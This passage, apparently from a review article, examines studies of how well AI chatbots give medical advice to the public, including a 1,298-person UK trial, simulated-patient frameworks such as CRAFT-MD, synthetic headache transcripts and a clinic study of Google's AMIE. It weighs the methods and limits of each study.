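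Hua and colleagues also give an example of how a conversation can go wrong at the start. When ChatGPT received the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" in July 2026, it listed possible causes, recommended small sips of fluid and bland food, gave some warning signs, and only then asked questions, including one about major medical conditions. If this person had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, but someone who stopped reading at the food advice would never mention the diabetes. A vignette that states the diabetes cannot reveal this problem, so some researchers put a person, or a language model playing one, between the vignette and the chatbot.

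### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested UK adults between August and October 2024. They wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and their combined lists became the reference answer. The scenarios include irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what to tell the chatbot.

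The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the web before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 replies. Participants chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant to that choice. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

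| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

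The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Together with the figures in the table, this implies that just over half of the control group also failed to name one.

The choice of care did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants were right in 43.0% of replies, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases on average, so many people would still have received the wrong advice even with perfect communication.

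### Where the relevant condition got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of replies when they had the whole scenario and in about 69% of conversations with participants. This 26-point drop was probably mainly due to participants leaving out facts. A further, larger drop of at least 34 points occurred between the chatbot's suggestions and the participants' final answers.

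Participants were not much better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Someone who picks at random between two suggestions, one of them relevant, will be right half the time, and half of 69% is close to what the participants achieved. Mentioning relevant conditions more often did not help either. Command R+ did so most often, but its users named the fewest on average.

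Lenient scoring may explain part of the gap between the models alone and their users. A reply counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' combined list, and wrong conditions were not penalized, so the models alone may have gained from naming more conditions than the participants, who averaged 1.33. The comparison with the control group is fairer, because all participants answered the same question in their own words. The lenient scoring also makes the participants' low scores more worrying than they look, since a relevant condition did not have to be the right diagnosis.

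### Thirty conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine never did. Several people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss. One participant deliberately withheld facts to check the chatbot's suggestions against them.

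The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused too much on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed errors and redirected the conversation.

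In the most alarming example, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. This pair shows that similar messages can receive dangerously different advice, but not how often that happens. Bean and colleagues call it an extreme case. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, goes further, reporting that slight changes in wording "frequently" led to dramatic differences. To measure the frequency, researchers would need to send many pairs of similar messages, as in a paraphrase test.

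Accounts of the study also differ on what went wrong. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risk to the models' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. The transcripts support that, but they also show that the outcome depended heavily on what people typed. The AAFP commentary concludes that chatbots must get much better at asking the right questions. Better questions would reduce the loss during the conversation, but people would still have to recognise the best suggestion afterwards.

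### Older models and people playing a part

All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. More medical knowledge could add little to the 94.9% the models achieved on their own. A newer chatbot could still help users more by asking better questions or giving clearer advice.

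The participants were also acting. They felt no pain or fear, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each, so some may have made less effort than a worried patient would. But they had every relevant fact in writing, which a patient does not. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger. The chatbot users also had to use the tool they were given, while the control group could choose a familiar one. The ten scenarios covered common conditions, so the results don't show what would happen with rare ones, for which a search engine may be less useful.

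The study did not record what each person would have answered without help. A trial registered as NCT07250516 does record this, according to a copy of the registration on the website Syfrah. It compares people's first guesses with their answers after they use either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine.

### Vague first messages and newer models

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested how three newer models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, respond to vague opening messages. They ran four short scripts in which the patient starts with a message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" and reveals more later. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply already gave home-care advice. In the script about a vomiting patient, none of the models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply.

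The exception was the patient who wrote "chest hurt", to whom all three models responded first with emergency warnings and also asked questions. The danger therefore seems greatest when the first message sounds harmless, and a test that used only alarming first messages would miss it.

The researchers then added an instruction to ask the most important questions first, to correct unsafe plans, and to write a short summary for the patient to read to a clinician. Early home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 conversations to none, and summaries rose from none to ten. These gains partly show that the models follow instructions, because the researchers scored the behaviour they had asked for. The models asked questions earlier, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient the most important one, about long-term illness or medicines, in its first reply. The study used only four scripts, so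 the counts show that the problem exists in newer models but not how common it is.

### How simulated patients work

A study with more than a thousand people takes weeks and costs money, and researchers have to repeat it when a new model comes out. A simulated patient, like the one in the August test, is a cheaper alternative. Researchers usually tell the language model that plays the patient to use everyday words, answer only what the chatbot asks and invent nothing.

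The main difficulty is handling questions that the vignette doesn't answer. Suppose the chatbot asks the woman with the sudden severe headache whether she has a fever, which her vignette does not mention. If the simulated patient says it doesn't know, the information is still missing. If it answers "no", it adds a fact that makes meningitis less likely. Researchers need to set a rule in advance for such questions and check a sample of conversations for invented answers.

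Studies use simulated patients in different ways, and the design determines what the result means.

| Design | Who asks the questions | Who gives the final answer | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The chatbot | The chatbot | Whether it can collect the facts and use them |
| Finished transcript | A fixed script | The chatbot | Whether it can use everyday answers and allow for gaps |
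| Simulated user | The chatbot or the user | The simulated user | The whole exchange, including which advice the user keeps |

### From written case to conversation

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used the conversation design in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*. Their method, CRAFT-MD, turns a written case into a dialogue between a chatbot and a simulated patient, and another language model then marks the diagnosis. They tested four models, all now old, on 2,000 cases taken mostly from US medical licensing exams, and GPT-4 did best.

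| What GPT-4 received | Correct with four options | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| The patient's opening description | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The same conversation, rewritten as a paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |

GPT-4 did better after a conversation than with the opening description alone, so its questions were useful, but it still scored about 20 points lower than with the written case. When the researchers rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, GPT-4 regained only 4.2 points when choosing from answer options and 0.8 when answering in free text. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from facts that never came up in the conversation, and only a little from the dialogue format. Dermatologists who read a sample of GPT-4's conversations about skin disease judged that it had collected the complete relevant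 history in 71% of them.

The free-text scores are probably too low, because experts found that some of the public cases fitted several diagnoses once the answer options were removed.

The dermatologists also checked the simulated patient in 180 conversations. Its answers were relevant and complete 94% of the time, and it used medical jargon in 7% of conversations. Johri and colleagues report that its answers to questions the vignette covered were 99.995% accurate. That figure cannot come from a simple count, because one error in 20,000 answers would require more than 100 answers per conversation. When a question went beyond the vignette, the simulated patient either had no information or denied the symptom. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that such unreliable answers may have lowered the models' scores.

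Other researchers have found a similar drop in accuracy from written cases to conversations. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* found one when it applied CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery board exam questions. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven newer models on 1,000 NEJM cases, which are usually difficult. The best model in conversation, GLM 5.3 Flash, gave a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4% of cases.

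### A thousand simulated headache consultations

*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) used finished transcripts to study missing information. For each case, a program chose one of 33 causes of headache or facial pain, picked facts that met the official diagnostic criteria, and filled in the remaining details at random. A language model then turned the facts into a patient's answers, varying the patient's style in seven ways, such as from terse to rambling or stoic to panicky. A second model checked the answers for invented facts.

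The simulated doctor asked every patient questions from the same script, in the same words. Each transcript covered either the whole script or only 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini received the finished transcripts and could not ask further questions. With the full script, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list of diagnoses for 97.5% of cases, and GPT-5-mini did so for 84.9%.

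The next table shows the results when most of the history was missing. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages and intervals.

| | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies given routine care or self-care | 7.0% (3 of 43) | 42.9% (18 of 42) | 9.3% (4 of 43) | 54.8% (23 of 42) |
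| Too little information to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Diagnoses per list | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |

Auger and Scott conclude that the models treat missing evidence of a disease as evidence that the patient does not have it. The lists stayed about the same length, which fits this conclusion because a shorter history should leave more possibilities open. However, the study scored the advice against the original diagnosis, and no doctors read the shortened transcripts to show how much caution was possible. Every transcript also ended with a normal neurological examination, and the question about urgency did not include an option to ask for more information. Even so, recommending routine care is hard to defend when four-fifths of the history is missing and nothing has ruled out an emergency.

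The abstract also reports that the models discouraged 100% of lumbar punctures (taking fluid from the lower back to look for signs of bleeding) in cases of subarachnoid haemorrhage, but this figure applies only to transcripts with 40% or less of the history. Among all the haemorrhage cases in which the timing called for the test, GPT-5.2 advised against it in 12.5% and GPT-5-mini in 18.8%. The published intervals imply that there were 16 such cases, so GPT-5.2 made this mistake in two and GPT-5-mini in three, and the 100% figure can be based on no more cases than these.

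GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice in 23.5% of emergencies involving women and 7.3% of those involving men. The women's cases were different from the men's, so they may have involved other diagnoses or had more information missing. A fairer test would run each transcript twice, changing only the patient's sex.

### Simulated users and real ones

Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. GPT-4o received a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots, then chose what care to seek and named possible conditions. In 300 conversations, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time. Both figures are well above those for real people using the same chatbots.

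The simulated users' choices also varied much less than those of real participants. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users chose the right care in all ten runs or in none.

A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find difficult. To check this, the researchers compared the scores of simulated and real users by linear regression. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users did too, on average. For the choice of care, the slopes were only 0.20 to 0.33. For identifying conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which means there was no useful relationship.

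These slopes are imprecise because each rests on ten scenarios. The experiment also used only one model and one prompt to simulate users. The prompt asked for short messages in plain language, but not for the mistakes real participants made, such as leaving out a key symptom or ignoring a good suggestion. A more realistic simulated user might predict people better, but its makers would have to show this by comparing it with real participants.

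Exam questions were no better as a substitute for testing with users. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

Simulated patients are still useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, since both can interview the same patient thousands of times. Johri and colleagues estimate that CRAFT-MD can run 10,000 conversations in two to three days. Poor results are more informative than good ones, because a chatbot that fails to ask a cooperative simulated patient about diabetes will probably fail to ask a real one. A good result, such as the 81.8% that the company behind August reported, shows that the chatbot can get the facts from a patient who answers every question clearly, but not how many real users would end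 up with the right answer.

### Ninety-eight patients at a clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients, in a real clinic rather than on vignettes. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. It asked about their problem, summarised their answers for them to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live. The analysis covers the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

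Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first for 55 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 (75%) and in its top seven for 88 (90%). The study's abstract leads with the 90%, but the top-1 and top-3 figures are more relevant to patients. Both are higher than the 33% and 50% that Fraser and colleagues found for GPT-4 with emergency department patients. AMIE used a newer model and could ask its own questions, but its patients were less seriously ill, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the higher figures.

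Every patient in the study used AMIE. Without a comparison group that used a search engine, a questionnaire or nothing, the study can't show whether the chatbot led to better diagnoses or better care. Other doctors rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses and those of the doctors who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in quality, but rated the treating doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

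That comparison cannot replace a control group. The treating doctors could examine the patients and read their records, and the researchers had sent them AMIE's conversation and suggested diagnoses, which may have influenced the doctors' lists. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two were equally good.

The same arrangement could have raised AMIE's measured accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a doctor's judgement. A doctor who had read AMIE's list might have adopted one of its suggestions, which would then count as correct. AMIE scored somewhat higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant, and the illnesses of the 52 may have been easier to recognise. A trial that showed the conversation to only half of the doctors, chosen at random,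 could distinguish between these explanations.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. By the Wilson formula, zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The supervisors stepped in with remarks three times, including once to rule out a possible emergency and once to explain when to seek emergency care. The patients were also low-risk, because clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study therefore shows little about how AMIE would handle emergencies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it, and many of its authors work for Google.

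The clinic study also did not test the step at which the Oxford participants lost most of the relevant conditions. AMIE's patients already had an appointment, so they did not have to decide which suggestion to believe or whether to seek care. A trial for home use would have to record what people do after the chat and compare it with what people do without a chatbot.
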